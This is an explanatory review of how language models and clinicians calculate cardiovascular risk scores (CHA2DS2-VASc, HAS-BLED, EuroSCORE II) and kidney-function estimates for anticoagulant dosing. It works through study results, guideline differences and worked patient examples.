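Most of these tests used short case reports or exam-style questions. *Development of an LLM pipeline exceeding physician-documented cardiovascular risk scores* (Roeschl, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) instead used documents from a specialist heart center in Berlin. The documents covered 179 patients who had undergone a catheter procedure called ablation for atrial fibrillation, and 76 with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. The models received the discharge letter for each ablation patient. For each patient with stenosis, they received two discharge letters and the reports of three heart examinations, joined into one long text. The documents were in German and the instructions in English.

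The models had to calculate three scores. CHA2DS2-VASc and HAS-BLED, which estimates the risk of bleeding, are calculated by adding up points. EuroSCORE II is an equation that predicts the risk of death after heart surgery. Two cardiologists worked out the correct scores from the same documents without seeing the treating physicians' scores, and a third settled their disagreements. The researchers removed the physicians' scores from the documents so that the models could not copy them.

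Roeschl and colleagues tested two OpenAI models (GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS 120B), Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models (Kimi K2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1), each in three set-ups. In the standalone set-up, the model received a single prompt and had to return every item of the score and the total. In the retrieval set-up, the model answered a separate question about each item using passages from the medical literature, and code calculated the total. In the extraction pipeline, the model also answered item by item and code calculated the total, but cardiology experts had written detailed instructions for finding each item. One instruction was to use the latest HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, to recognize diabetes that the letter did not mention.

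| Source of the score | Mean agreement with the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) | Mean error (RMSE) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction pipeline | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Retrieval, with code for the total | 0.39 | 1.85 |
| Standalone model | 0.32 | 5.81 |
| Treating physicians | 0.31 | 1.34 |

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much two sets of ratings agree beyond chance. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected from pairing the same ratings at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. Roeschl and colleagues calculated alpha for risk categories rather than exact scores, so it measures whether a patient ends up on the right side of a threshold. The cutoffs were 2 for CHA2DS2-VASc, 3 for HAS-BLED, and 4% and 8% for EuroSCORE II.

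Alpha can be low even when most of the scores are right. Suppose experts place 90 of 100 patients above a threshold and a doctor places all 100 there. They agree on 90% of the patients, but the doctor has not distinguished between any of them, and alpha is 1 − 0.100 ÷ 0.0955, or about −0.05. As a rule of thumb, Krippendorff considers ratings reliable when alpha is at least 0.80 and good enough for tentative conclusions when it is at least 0.667, so even the pipelines fall slightly short of the 0.80 standard.

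The root mean squared error (RMSE) measures the typical distance from the experts' score, giving extra weight to large mistakes. The averages in the table mix points with percentage points because EuroSCORE II is a percentage. A few very wrong EuroSCORE II results can therefore dominate the average for standalone models.

Agreement was only half as high in the retrieval set-up as in the pipeline, although code calculated the total in both. Roeschl and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in extracting information from the record. The passages from the literature gave the models background, and sometimes irrelevant material, but not the working rules that an experienced cardiologist applies to a messy discharge letter. A product that combines literature search with a calculator could have the same weakness.

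### Correct items and a wrong total

Standalone models were good at adding up points. Roeschl and colleagues used code to recalculate each total from the items the model had reported. For CHA2DS2-VASc, the recalculated total matched the model's own in more than 97% of cases for every model. Without a calculator, many of the models did at least as well as the treating physicians on the two points-based scores.

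EuroSCORE II was a different matter. The equation multiplies each risk factor by a published weight, adds the products and a constant to get a sum *y*, and converts it into a risk:

risk = e^*y* ÷ (1 + e^*y*)

Without a calculator, a model has to supply the weights itself, add decimals and evaluate an exponential. For five of the six models, the reported risk exactly matched the risk recalculated from the model's own items in 0% to 15.8% of cases. Rounding can't explain the mismatches, because the errors were large and most models systematically overestimated the risk. The comparison does not show whether the models used the wrong weights or miscalculated with the right ones.

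In this equation, an error of 0.1 in the sum can move a patient across the 4% threshold, because the risk is 3.9% if *y* is −3.2 and 4.3% if *y* is −3.1.

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on EuroSCORE II than the other standalone models, but many of its results did not follow from the items it had listed. A doctor who confirmed all those items against the record would still not know whether the percentage was right. Checking a standalone model's displayed working is therefore no substitute for recalculating the result.

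A points score can also be wrong when nearly every item is right. Standalone models got 93.0% of HAS-BLED items right on average. The score has nine items, so if mistakes were independent, all nine would be right in about 52% of patients. The pipelines got 99.3% of items right, which by the same calculation gives about 94% of patients. Many of the standalone models' errors came from using a term's everyday meaning instead of the score's definition, as with hypertension in HAS-BLED.

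The pipelines did worst on EuroSCORE II items that call for judgment, such as the NYHA class, which grades how much heart failure limits a person's activity. The cardiologists also disagreed with each other most on these items, so some of the pipelines' answers that were counted as errors may be defensible readings of an unclear letter.

### Comparison with the treating physicians

The study's title says that the pipeline exceeded the scores physicians had documented, and the pipeline's scores did agree more closely with the experts'. The physicians tended to underestimate risk. They had recorded a HAS-BLED score for only 20.1% of the patients with atrial fibrillation, and those scores agreed with the experts' no better than chance (alpha −0.06).

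The doctors' scores were lower than the experts'. Roeschl and colleagues suggest that doctors forget the exact definitions or, when short of time, copy an old score from a previous visit. The doctors may also have known things about their patients that weren't in the record, but undocumented risk factors would normally have made their scores higher.

Some of these differences could have affected treatment. Among 142 patients with a documented CHA2DS2-VASc score, the pipeline using DeepSeek-R1 correctly moved 11 up to the threshold for an anticoagulant and 2 below it. Both the pipeline and the physicians missed another 2 who belonged above it. At least 15 of the 142 documented scores, or about one in ten, were on the wrong side of the threshold. The study used a cutoff of 2 for both men and women, but the 2020 European guideline recommended treatment for women from a score of 3, so the case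 for treating some of the 11 may be weaker. No one tested whether changing the treatment would have helped these patients.

The comparison uses physicians' scores from routine notes, which they had no chance to recalculate. Nobody tested how accurate they would have been with a validated calculator, the definitions and enough time. The cardiologists who set the standard had a form that defined every item, and the pipeline had similar instructions, so part of its lead over the physicians may come from following the same conventions as the cardiologists. The results are strong evidence against using a remembered or copied score to check a model. If a doctor recalls a CHA2DS2-VASc of 1 and the model returns 3, the doctor's figure is no more trustworthy than the model's until someone recalculates the score.

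It is unknown how well the pipeline would work at other hospitals. The study was retrospective and took place at a single center. The experts wrote the instructions by hand and may have fitted them to the way the center's doctors write letters. The researchers also corrected scanning errors that affected relevant values and included only patients with the necessary digital documents. A hospital using the same pipeline would have to deal with missing reports and uncorrected scanning errors.

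### The errors that remain

Zhong and colleagues give the most detailed count of the errors that remain when code does the calculation. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to extract the inputs, and used programs written by GPT-5.5 to calculate the results. This system answered 86.7% of 1,100 cases correctly, compared with 69.5% when they trained the same small model to give the answers directly. Of the system's 146 wrong answers, 80 involved at least one wrong input. In the other 66, the inputs were right but the program or the form of its answer was wrong.

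The extraction model got 97.5% of individual inputs right, but the calculators need about six inputs each on average, and a single wrong one can make the result wrong. Most of the input errors occurred in scores that require clinical interpretation, such as HEART and the Wells score for clots in the lungs. The model did much better on laboratory equations, whose inputs are mostly plain numbers.

One of the input errors concerned a 47-year-old man with chest pain who had diabetes and hypertension and took atorvastatin, a cholesterol-lowering drug. The answer key counted high cholesterol as a third risk factor because he took atorvastatin, which gave a HEART score of 5. The model did not infer this, so the score came out as 4. Both scores mean moderate risk, so the difference would probably not have changed his care. The key is also open to question, because guidelines recommend statins for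 most people of his age with diabetes, whatever their cholesterol. A calculator cannot determine whether he had high cholesterol, so a doctor would have to look for a cholesterol result or ask him.

One of the programs had a more serious error. A patient was taking 162.935 mg of hydrocortisone, and the program had to calculate the equivalent dose of dexamethasone, a stronger steroid. It searched for the word "cortisone" before "hydrocortisone". Since the longer name contains the shorter one, it treated the drug as cortisone and returned 4.89 mg. The usual conversion of 20 mg of hydrocortisone to 0.75 mg of dexamethasone gives 6.11 mg, so the program's dose was 20% too low. (The benchmark's answer of 6.029 mg is also slightly off, apparently because of early rounding.) The error remained after the program was tested on eight random examples, and it would affect every patient on hydrocortisone.

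Some of the 66 program errors only broke the benchmark's conventions for dates or rounding and would not mislead a doctor. The study also covers only the 55 calculators for which Zhong and colleagues had built programs. Still, it shows that code written by a model needs validation even if it runs. Someone has to check its formula and its handling of drug names and units before clinicians rely on it.

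When a validated calculator did the calculation, repeating the arithmetic will seldom find an error, so the time is better spent checking the inputs. For the 78-year-old man, that means finding the latest creatinine and a recent weight in his record before looking at the values the model sent to the calculator.

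## Stroke and bleeding scores for anticoagulation

The stroke score CHA2DS2-VASc and the bleeding score HAS-BLED only require adding whole numbers, which language models do well. Most errors come from the item definitions, which differ between the two scores and sometimes between versions of the same score.

### The items in CHA2DS2-VASc

The definitions below come from the European Society of Cardiology's atrial fibrillation guideline (ESC, 2024), except for the last item, which the guideline no longer includes.

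| Item | Definition | Points |
|---|---|---|
| C: heart failure | Symptoms and signs of heart failure, or an ejection fraction of 40% or less without symptoms | 1 |
| H: hypertension | Resting pressure above 140/90 mmHg on at least two occasions, or current treatment | 1 |
| A2: age | 75 or older | 2 |
| D: diabetes | Type 1 or type 2, or treatment with glucose-lowering drugs | 1 |
| S2: stroke | Previous stroke, transient ischemic attack (a brief stroke-like episode) or clot in another artery | 2 |
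| V: vascular disease | Coronary disease, including angina and previous heart attack; peripheral artery disease; complex plaque in the aorta | 1 |
| A: age | 65 to 74 | 1 |
| Sc: sex | Female | 1 |

The ejection fraction is the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. A patient with heart failure gets the point even when this share is normal.

The 78-year-old man gets two points for age and one for hypertension, so his score is 3. Today's reading of 138/80 makes no difference because he takes blood pressure tablets.

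ESC recommends an anticoagulant for patients who score 2 or more without the sex point, and advises doctors to consider one at a score of 1. It gives its top evidence grade, A, to the finding that anticoagulants prevent strokes in high-risk patients, but its lowest, C, to the cutoff of 2. ESC also calls the predictive value of stroke scores in general "modest", so even a correct score is only a rough estimate of a patient's risk.

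Some patients need an anticoagulant whatever their score, including those with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy (thickened heart muscle) or cardiac amyloidosis (a buildup of abnormal protein in the heart). A model could correctly calculate a score of 0 for one of these patients and still be wrong to advise against treatment.

### The version without a point for sex

In 2024, the ESC replaced CHA2DS2-VASc with CHA2DS2-VA, which drops only the sex item. An Australian guideline had introduced this version in 2018. The ESC gave three reasons: female sex modifies stroke risk depending on age but is not itself a risk factor, the extra point complicates practice, and the old score did not provide for non-binary and transgender patients. Isabelle Van Gelder, who chaired the guideline group, called the change "an enormous simplification" in Medicom's *Guidelines for the management of atrial fibrillation*.

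The US guideline, ACC/AHA (2023), predates the European change and still uses the older score as its main example. It bases treatment on the patient's yearly risk of a clot, estimated with "a validated clinical risk score, such as CHA2DS2-VASc" (Guideline Central, *Management of Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*). The usual threshold for recommending treatment is a score of 2 for men and 3 for women. Guideline groups revise their advice every few years, so a doctor should also check which edition is in force locally.

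A man gets the same total from both versions. A woman's CHA2DS2-VASc is always one point higher than her CHA2DS2-VA, but so is the threshold. The two versions therefore lead to the same recommendation as long as nobody combines the score from one with the threshold from the other. For a 67-year-old woman with no other risk factors, the possible results are:

| Score | Threshold for recommending treatment | Her total | Result |
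|---|---|---|---|
| CHA2DS2-VA | 2 | 1 | Consider treatment |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 3 for women | 2 | Consider treatment |
| CHA2DS2-VASc | 2, taken from the other version | 2 | Treatment recommended, by mistake |

The opposite mistake can lead to undertreatment. A 70-year-old woman with hypertension has a CHA2DS2-VA of 2, so the European guideline recommends an anticoagulant. If a model compares that 2 with the older threshold of 3 for women, it may describe treatment as optional.

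Experts disagree about whether to leave sex out of the stroke score. The review *Stroke prevention in atrial fibrillation* points out that removing it rests on expert consensus, and argues that women with atrial fibrillation have a higher risk of stroke than men even after allowing for other risk factors, and that doctors undertreat them. *Clinical implications of the recalibrated CHA₂DS₂-VA score for women after ischemic stroke* examined 161 patients with atrial fibrillation who had had a stroke. Eleven of the 81 women had a CHA₂DS₂-VA score of 1 or less, compared with one of the 80 men.

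These numbers are weak evidence against the new version. The 11 women would have scored 2 or less on CHA2DS2-VASc, which is also below the older threshold for women. The study included only people who had a stroke, so it can't show how many women with the same low scores never had one.

CHA2DS2-VA has more than one definition. The New Zealand Heart Foundation counts vascular disease only if the patient has had a heart attack or has peripheral artery disease or complex aortic plaque. A 66-year-old man whose only risk factors are his age and angina scores 2 under the European definition and 1 under the New Zealand one. Only the score of 2 reaches the European threshold for recommending treatment.

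### The items in HAS-BLED

HAS-BLED has nine items, each worth one point:

| Item | Definition |
|---|---|
| H: hypertension | Systolic pressure (the upper number) above 160 mmHg |
| A: abnormal kidney function | Dialysis, kidney transplant, or creatinine above 200 µmol/L (2.3 mg/dL) |
| A: abnormal liver function | Cirrhosis, or markedly abnormal liver blood tests |
| S: stroke | Previous stroke |
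| B: bleeding | Previous serious bleeding, or a tendency to bleed |
| L: labile INR | Unstable clotting tests in a patient taking warfarin, an older anticoagulant |
| E: elderly | Older than 65 |
| D: drugs | Aspirin, similar antiplatelet drugs, or anti-inflammatory drugs such as ibuprofen |
| D: alcohol | Heavy drinking |

The usual limits for the liver item are bilirubin above twice, and liver enzymes above three times, the upper limit of normal. Published papers do not always apply the items the same way. In the registry study *Adverse Events and Clinical Correlates in Asian Patients with Atrial Fibrillation*, drugs and alcohol share a single point, so a heavy drinker who takes ibuprofen gets one point under that definition and two under the original.

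Several HAS-BLED items resemble items in CHA2DS2-VASc but have different cutoffs. A patient who is exactly 65 gets a point for age in CHA2DS2-VASc but not in HAS-BLED. Treated hypertension earns a point in CHA2DS2-VASc, while HAS-BLED requires a systolic pressure above 160, with or without treatment.

The 78-year-old man has a HAS-BLED score of 2, with one point for age and one for ibuprofen. His systolic pressure of 138 adds no point because it is below 160. His creatinine clearance of 48.5 mL/min is low enough to affect the dose of some drugs, but he doesn't get the kidney point because his creatinine of 97 µmol/L is less than half the cutoff.

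Doctors usually call a score of 3 or more high risk, so one extra point would change his category. The table shows how two common mistakes affect his total.

| How the model scores him | Hypertension | Age | Ibuprofen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Counts treated hypertension | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Misses the ibuprofen | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes both mistakes | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

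In the last row the mistakes cancel out, so a doctor who compares only the totals would accept the answer, and nobody would stop the ibuprofen. The doctor therefore has to compare the items as well as the total.

### What a high bleeding score is for

A wrong HAS-BLED score can put a patient in the high-risk group by mistake. The doctor may then treat "high risk" as a reason to withhold the anticoagulant, which would be a mistake even if the score were right.

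The ESC advises that bleeding risk factors are rarely a reason to withhold an anticoagulant, because the risk of stroke without one is often greater than the risk of major bleeding. Age, hypertension and previous stroke count toward both the stroke and bleeding scores. Decera Clinical, a teaching site, explains that withholding treatment because of a high HAS-BLED score can therefore leave patients at high risk of stroke unprotected.

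Doctors check for bleeding risks so that they can correct them. The US guideline recommends looking for factors such as previous bleeding and drugs that promote it "in order to identify possible interventions", according to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle*. For this man, the obvious step is to stop the ibuprofen if he can manage without it, which would lower his HAS-BLED score to 1. His blood pressure adds no point to the score but still needs attention, because the ESC recommends a treated systolic pressure of 120 to 129 mmHg for most adults.

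The guideline recommends no particular bleeding score, citing the scores' uncertain accuracy and the risk that doctors will withhold treatment from patients who need it. MDCalc's CHA2DS2-VA page still suggests HAS-BLED as one way to assess bleeding risk. The two positions are compatible if the doctor uses the score as a checklist of risk factors to correct.

### How well clinicians know the items

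*The interpretation of CHA2DS2-VASc score components in clinical practice* (Zhang, Lenarczyk and colleagues, 2020) reports a survey of members of the European Heart Rhythm Association and related groups. Of the 6,065 people contacted, 439 completed the survey, and nearly nine in ten of those were cardiologists or heart rhythm specialists. Even in this expert group, 64.2% relied entirely on memory to calculate the score.

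Respondents had the most trouble with heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. Only 27.1% accepted that it earns the point, although a patient with clear signs of heart failure qualifies whatever the scan shows. Only 45.9% felt fully confident about what counts as vascular disease.

By contrast, 72.3% felt confident about hypertension, but many of their answers were wrong. Only 64.2% gave the point to a patient whose blood pressure was well controlled on tablets, so more than a third would have scored the 78-year-old man too low. A clinic reading above 140/90 was enough for 54.9%. Zhang and colleagues counted this as an error because the definition requires two high readings. They may have overcounted, since the answer option didn't specify a single reading and some respondents may have had repeated readings in mind.

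Kaya, Batak and colleagues (2026) found similar problems with the new version of the score in a more recent survey, *The interpretation of CHA2DS2-VA score components in clinical practice*. They questioned 197 physicians in Turkey between July and September 2025. Vascular disease was again the hardest item, and 46.7% of the physicians relied mainly on memory.

Both surveys counted angina as a wrong answer for vascular disease. That was right in 2020, but the 2024 European definition includes angina, so the physicians whom Kaya and colleagues marked wrong may have been following the current guideline. A model's training data contains both definitions, so its answer may reflect either.

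Calculator websites may define a score's items differently from the guidelines. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues found that MDCalc's vascular item listed previous heart attack, peripheral artery disease and aortic plaque, while that year's European guideline also included significant narrowing of the coronary arteries on an angiogram. A patient with narrowed coronary arteries who had never had a heart attack could therefore score a point lower on the website. The labels may have changed since, but a doctor still needs to read the definition behind each box before ticking it.

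### How models handle the same items

Models make some of the same mistakes as clinicians. In the Berlin study by Roeschl and colleagues, standalone models often gave the HAS-BLED point for hypertension to patients whose blood pressure was well controlled. Giving the models passages from the medical literature improved their answers on this item but not their HAS-BLED totals overall.

Results on artificial patients are more favorable. *Clinical Risk Computation by Large Language Models Using Validated Risk Scores* had three models calculate five risk scores from 100 computer-generated patient notes. According to a machine-written summary of the paper, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed almost perfectly with the correct results on most scores, but all three models struggled with the more complex Framingham score for heart disease. Generated notes probably state each risk factor more plainly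 than a real discharge letter does, so these results are weak evidence that a model will recognize treated hypertension or an old stroke in a patient's record.

### Which items to check first

If the patient is a woman, the doctor should first confirm which version of the stroke score the model used and which threshold it applied. No study has ranked the items below by model error, so their order is a judgment based on how often clinicians or models misread them and the effect a single mistake can have.

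1. **Hypertension in HAS-BLED.** Models often award this point wrongly, and it moves a patient from 2 to 3. Look for a systolic pressure above 160.
2. **Heart failure in the stroke score.** Nearly three-quarters of the European respondents did not accept heart failure with a normal ejection fraction. Missing it can lower a score from 2 to 1.
3. **Vascular disease.** Clinicians find this item difficult, and the definitions disagree about angina. It can also decide whether a patient reaches 2.
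4. **Hypertension in the stroke score.** More than a third of the European respondents would not have counted controlled pressure. Check the medication list as well as the readings.
5. **Drugs in HAS-BLED.** The surveys did not cover this item. Ask the patient about aspirin and anti-inflammatory drugs bought without a prescription.
6. **Previous stroke and age.** These are easier to recognize, but a missed stroke lowers the score by two points, enough to take a patient from 2 to 0. An age copied from an old letter can also cost a point if the patient has since turned 65 or 75.

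The 78-year-old man's stroke score is 3, so he would still meet the treatment threshold if he lost a point. His bleeding score is one point below the high-risk range, so one missed point would change his risk group. His doctor should therefore check his recent blood pressure readings first and then ask what he takes for pain.

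## Kidney function and dose adjustment

The right anticoagulant dose for the 78-year-old man may depend on his kidney function. His creatinine clearance is 48.5 mL/min, but the eGFR on his laboratory report is about 69 mL/min/1.73 m². Both figures are correct and come from the same blood sample, but they lead to different doses of rivaroxaban because the US label sets its cutoff at a creatinine clearance of 50 mL/min. A model that applies this cutoff to the eGFR can therefore recommend the wrong dose even if its arithmetic is correct.

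### The two equations

The Cockcroft-Gault equation estimates creatinine clearance in mL/min:

creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), then × 0.85 for women

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in mg/dL. Muscle produces creatinine, so if two people have the same blood level, the one with more muscle must be clearing more of it. The equation uses weight as a rough substitute for muscle. The term (140 − age) lowers the result as people get older, and the factor of 0.85 allows for women's lower average muscle mass. The constant 72 fits the equation to the data Cockcroft and Gault published in 1976, which came from 249 patients, nearly all of them men.

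For the man in the example, the divisor is 72 × 1.1 = 79.2, which gives his clearance of 48.5 mL/min.

The 2021 CKD-EPI equation estimates the glomerular filtration rate, which is the volume of fluid that the kidneys filter each minute. It gives the result for a body surface area of 1.73 m², a conventional figure for an average adult:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ *k*)^*a* × 0.9938^age, then × 1.012 for women

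The value of *k* is 0.7 for women and 0.9 for men. The exponent *a* is −1.200 if creatinine is above *k*. At or below *k*, it is −0.241 for women and −0.302 for men, so small differences in a low creatinine have little effect on the result. The equation does not include weight.

The man's eGFR takes four steps:

1. Divide creatinine by *k*: 1.1 ÷ 0.9 = 1.222.
2. Raise this to the power of −1.200: 0.786.
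3. Raise 0.9938 to the power of his age, 78: 0.616.
4. Multiply: 142 × 0.786 × 0.616 = about 69 mL/min/1.73 m².

The 2009 version of the equation gives about 64 for the same man, or 74 if he is Black, because it includes a factor for race. The 2021 version removed that factor.

Much of the gap between 48.5 and 69 arises because the equations treat age differently. If weight and creatinine stay the same from age 40 to 78, the Cockcroft-Gault result falls by 38% and the CKD-EPI result by 21%. The man's low weight also widens the gap. If he weighed 72 kg instead of 62, his creatinine clearance would be 56.4 mL/min, but his eGFR would not change.

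### Why laboratories and drug labels use different estimates

A laboratory can calculate eGFR automatically with the CKD-EPI equation because it already has the patient's age, sex and creatinine. It usually doesn't have the patient's weight, which Cockcroft-Gault requires. CKD-EPI also agrees better than Cockcroft-Gault, on average, with direct measurements of filtration, so it is more suitable for diagnosing and following kidney disease.

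Drug labels often use creatinine clearance because Cockcroft-Gault was the standard equation when manufacturers tested the drugs. In ROCKET AF, the main trial of rivaroxaban in atrial fibrillation, patients with a clearance of 30 to 49 mL/min took 15 mg a day instead of 20. The man's clearance of 48.5 mL/min would have put him in the 15 mg group. His eGFR of 69 may be closer to his true filtration rate, but the trial did not use eGFR to set doses. A doctor who applies the trial's cutoff to eGFR gives some patients a different dose from the one similar patients received in the trial.

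### What each anticoagulant label requires

The table lists the main US dose rules for atrial fibrillation and applies them to the man. The last column shows the results if a model uses 69 as his creatinine clearance.

| Drug | Rule | His dose | Dose using 69 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivaroxaban | 20 mg once daily above 50 mL/min; 15 mg at 50 or below | 15 mg once daily | 20 mg once daily |
| Edoxaban | 60 mg once daily above 50 and up to 95 mL/min; 30 mg from 15 to 50; avoid above 95 | 30 mg once daily | 60 mg once daily |
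| Dabigatran | 150 mg twice daily above 30 mL/min; 75 mg twice daily from 15 to 30 | 150 mg twice daily | 150 mg twice daily |
| Apixaban | 5 mg twice daily; 2.5 mg twice daily if at least two apply: age 80 or older, weight 60 kg or less, creatinine 1.5 mg/dL or more | 5 mg twice daily | 5 mg twice daily |

The wrong estimate raises his rivaroxaban dose by a third and doubles his edoxaban dose. It doesn't change his dabigatran dose, because both estimates are above 30, or his apixaban dose, because the apixaban rule uses neither estimate. The table leaves out drug interactions and dialysis, and manufacturers revise their labels, so a doctor needs to check any dose against the drug's current label.

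For apixaban, a model may make the opposite mistake and recommend a lower dose because the clearance is below 50, as it would for rivaroxaban. The man meets none of the three apixaban criteria for a reduced dose, so he needs the full 5 mg twice daily. Half that dose could leave him poorly protected against stroke. Even if his weight fell to 60 kg, he would meet only one criterion and stay on the full dose until he turned 80.

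Teaching slides from the UConn School of Pharmacy (2026) describe a patient with a creatinine of 1.8 mg/dL and an eGFR of about 35 who takes apixaban 5 mg twice daily. The US label counts this creatinine as one criterion for reducing the dose but does not use eGFR. The dose is therefore right unless the patient is also at least 80 years old or weighs 60 kg or less, even though it looks high for such poor kidney function.

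The dose also depends on the diagnosis, so a model can't determine it from clearance alone. The 15 mg dose of rivaroxaban for reduced clearance applies to atrial fibrillation. If the man had a clot in his leg instead, the dose on the US label would be 15 mg twice daily for three weeks and then 20 mg once daily, with no reduction for a clearance of 48.5.

Labels also differ between countries. In Europe, the lower rivaroxaban dose starts below 50 mL/min, so a patient with a clearance of exactly 50 gets 20 mg there and 15 mg in the United States. The European apixaban label also lowers the dose for anyone with a clearance of 15 to 29 mL/min, regardless of age or weight, and the European edoxaban label halves the dose for anyone weighing 60 kg or less. If a reply cites "the label" without naming the country, the doctor has to find out which rule the model applied.

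### Actual, ideal or adjusted weight

The Cockcroft-Gault equation uses one of three weights. Actual weight is what the scales show. Ideal weight is an estimate based on height and sex. For men, it is 50 kg plus 0.91 kg for every centimeter above 152.4, and for women, it is 45.5 kg plus the same amount per centimeter. Adjusted weight, which pharmacists often use for patients with obesity, is ideal weight plus 40% of the difference between actual and ideal.

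Suppose the 78-year-old man is 170 cm tall. His ideal weight is 66 kg, 4 kg more than he weighs. If a model uses the ideal weight, his estimated clearance becomes 62 × 66 ÷ 79.2 = 51.7 mL/min, and the rivaroxaban dose rises to 20 mg. Clinicians usually use actual weight for anyone who weighs less than their ideal weight, so the right figure for him is 48.5 mL/min.

The choice makes a much larger difference in obesity. A 60-year-old man of the same height weighs 120 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL:

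| Weight used | Value | Creatinine clearance |
|---|---|---|
| Actual | 120 kg | 88.9 mL/min |
| Adjusted | 87.6 kg | 64.9 mL/min |
| Ideal | 66 kg | 48.9 mL/min |

The US rivaroxaban label specifies actual weight, so this man gets 20 mg. A model that uses ideal weight, as many hospital protocols do for other drugs, would recommend 15 mg. For some antibiotics, using actual weight could overestimate his clearance and make the dose too high, because fat produces no creatinine. The doctor has to check which weight the dosing rule for each drug is based on.

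### Mistakes with units

If a model reads the man's creatinine of 97 µmol/L as 97 mg/dL, it will calculate his clearance as 0.55 mL/min. If it is given the same creatinine as 1.1 mg/dL and reads that as 1.1 µmol/L, it will calculate more than 4,000 mL/min. Doctors should notice that both results are wrong.

Mistaking pounds for kilograms is more dangerous. The man weighs about 137 lb, and if a model treats this as 137 kg, his calculated clearance is 62 × 137 ÷ 79.2 = 107 mL/min. That would be plausible for a healthy young adult, so the error is easy to miss unless the reader remembers that the patient is 78. A clearance of 107 mL/min would put him on 20 mg of rivaroxaban and, under the US label, rule out edoxaban.

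The version of Cockcroft-Gault for creatinine in µmol/L replaces the 72 with a multiplier of 1.23 for men or 1.04 for women, and the 1.04 already includes the 0.85 reduction for women. A model that uses 1.04 and also multiplies by 0.85 reduces a woman's result twice. For an 85-year-old woman who weighs 45 kg and has a creatinine of 80 µmol/L (0.9 mg/dL), the correct clearance is 55 × 45 × 1.04 ÷ 80 = 32 mL/min. The double reduction gives 27 mL/min, which is below the cutoff of 30 for dabigatran and halves her dose under the US label.

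Frail patients may have a very low creatinine because they have little muscle, so some hospitals' protocols round it up to 0.8 or 1.0 mg/dL before calculating creatinine clearance. An 80-year-old woman who weighs 50 kg and has a creatinine of 0.5 mg/dL has a calculated clearance of 71 mL/min, or 35 if someone rounds the creatinine up to 1.0. The evidence for rounding is poor, and neither figure is reliable for such a patient. If a model's result is about half or twice the doctor's, rounding is one possible reason.

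### Indexed and de-indexed eGFR

The "/1.73 m²" in a laboratory eGFR means that the result is indexed, or scaled to a standard body size. Indexing makes patients easier to compare, but how fast the kidneys clear a drug depends on the patient's actual, unscaled filtration rate. The de-indexed eGFR is the laboratory value multiplied by the patient's own body surface area and divided by 1.73. One common formula for surface area in square meters is the square root of (height in cm × weight in kg ÷ 3,600).

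The next table compares the estimates for the three patients above whose creatinine was not rounded, assuming the 85-year-old woman is 150 cm tall.

| Patient | Surface area | Indexed eGFR | De-indexed eGFR | Creatinine clearance (actual weight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man, 78, 62 kg | 1.71 m² | 69 | 68 | 49 |
| Man, 60, 120 kg | 2.38 m² | 53 | 73 | 89 |
| Woman, 85, 45 kg | 1.37 m² | 63 | 50 | 32 |

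De-indexing adds 20 mL/min to the heavy man's eGFR and subtracts 13 from the small woman's. The 78-year-old's eGFR hardly changes because his surface area is close to 1.73 m². A model that converts his eGFR to mL/min corrects the unit but still hasn't calculated his creatinine clearance, and using 68 would still lead to the wrong rivaroxaban dose.

If a model outputs "eGFR 68 mL/min", the reader can't tell whether the model de-indexed the result or left out "/1.73 m²". For the heavy man, either 53 or 73 could appear under the same label.

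### When creatinine is changing

Both equations assume that blood creatinine is steady, meaning that the body produces as much as the kidneys remove. After a sudden kidney injury, creatinine takes days to build up, so the estimate lags behind the real loss of function.

In an extreme case, the 78-year-old man's kidneys stop working completely overnight. The next morning his creatinine might be 2.0 mg/dL, and Cockcroft-Gault would give 26.7 mL/min although his true clearance is close to zero. A day later his creatinine would be higher and the estimate lower, even though his kidney function had not changed. During recovery, creatinine falls more slowly than kidney function improves, so the equations underestimate kidney function.

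In Krohn-Grimberghe's example, a 51-year-old man's creatinine doubled in six days. The benchmark's correct answer of 30.3 mL/min is a doubtful basis for dosing, because his true clearance was probably lower if his creatinine was still rising.

When creatinine is unstable, the doctor has to look at its trend and the urine output, repeat the blood test and, for drugs such as vancomycin, measure the drug's level in the blood. Changing the equation, weight or unit does not solve the problem. A model given only one creatinine value cannot detect that it is unstable. Even the 78-year-old man's result should be checked again, because ibuprofen can reduce kidney function and his creatinine may change after he stops taking it.

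### What regulators and kidney societies advise

Official advice is moving toward eGFR for drug dosing, but faster in some places than others. In 2019 the British medicines regulator, the MHRA, advised that eGFR is suitable for most drugs in adults of average build. It recommended Cockcroft-Gault instead for direct-acting oral anticoagulants (which include all four drugs in the dose table), patients aged 75 or older, people with very high or low muscle mass, and drugs with a narrow margin between an effective and a harmful dose. The 78-year-old man falls under two of these exceptions.

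The US Food and Drug Administration's 2024 guidance describes how companies should study new drugs in people with reduced kidney function. It accepts current eGFR equations and calls for de-indexed values in dosing. Future labels may therefore set their cutoffs in eGFR, but the guidance does not change the labels of older drugs.

KDIGO, an international body that writes kidney guidelines, said in 2024 that eGFR from creatinine is appropriate for drug dosing in most people. It suggested using de-indexed values at extremes of body weight. When a decision needs more accuracy, it suggested adding cystatin C, a blood protein that depends less on muscle, or measuring filtration directly. It also warned doctors to adapt doses when kidney function is not steady.

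In 2025, a US National Kidney Foundation workgroup published a consensus that favors replacing Cockcroft-Gault with the race-free eGFR equations, de-indexed for body surface area when used for dosing. The workgroup has a good case because Cockcroft-Gault was derived from a small, mostly male group using an outdated laboratory method, and hospitals that use two estimates side by side will sometimes confuse them.

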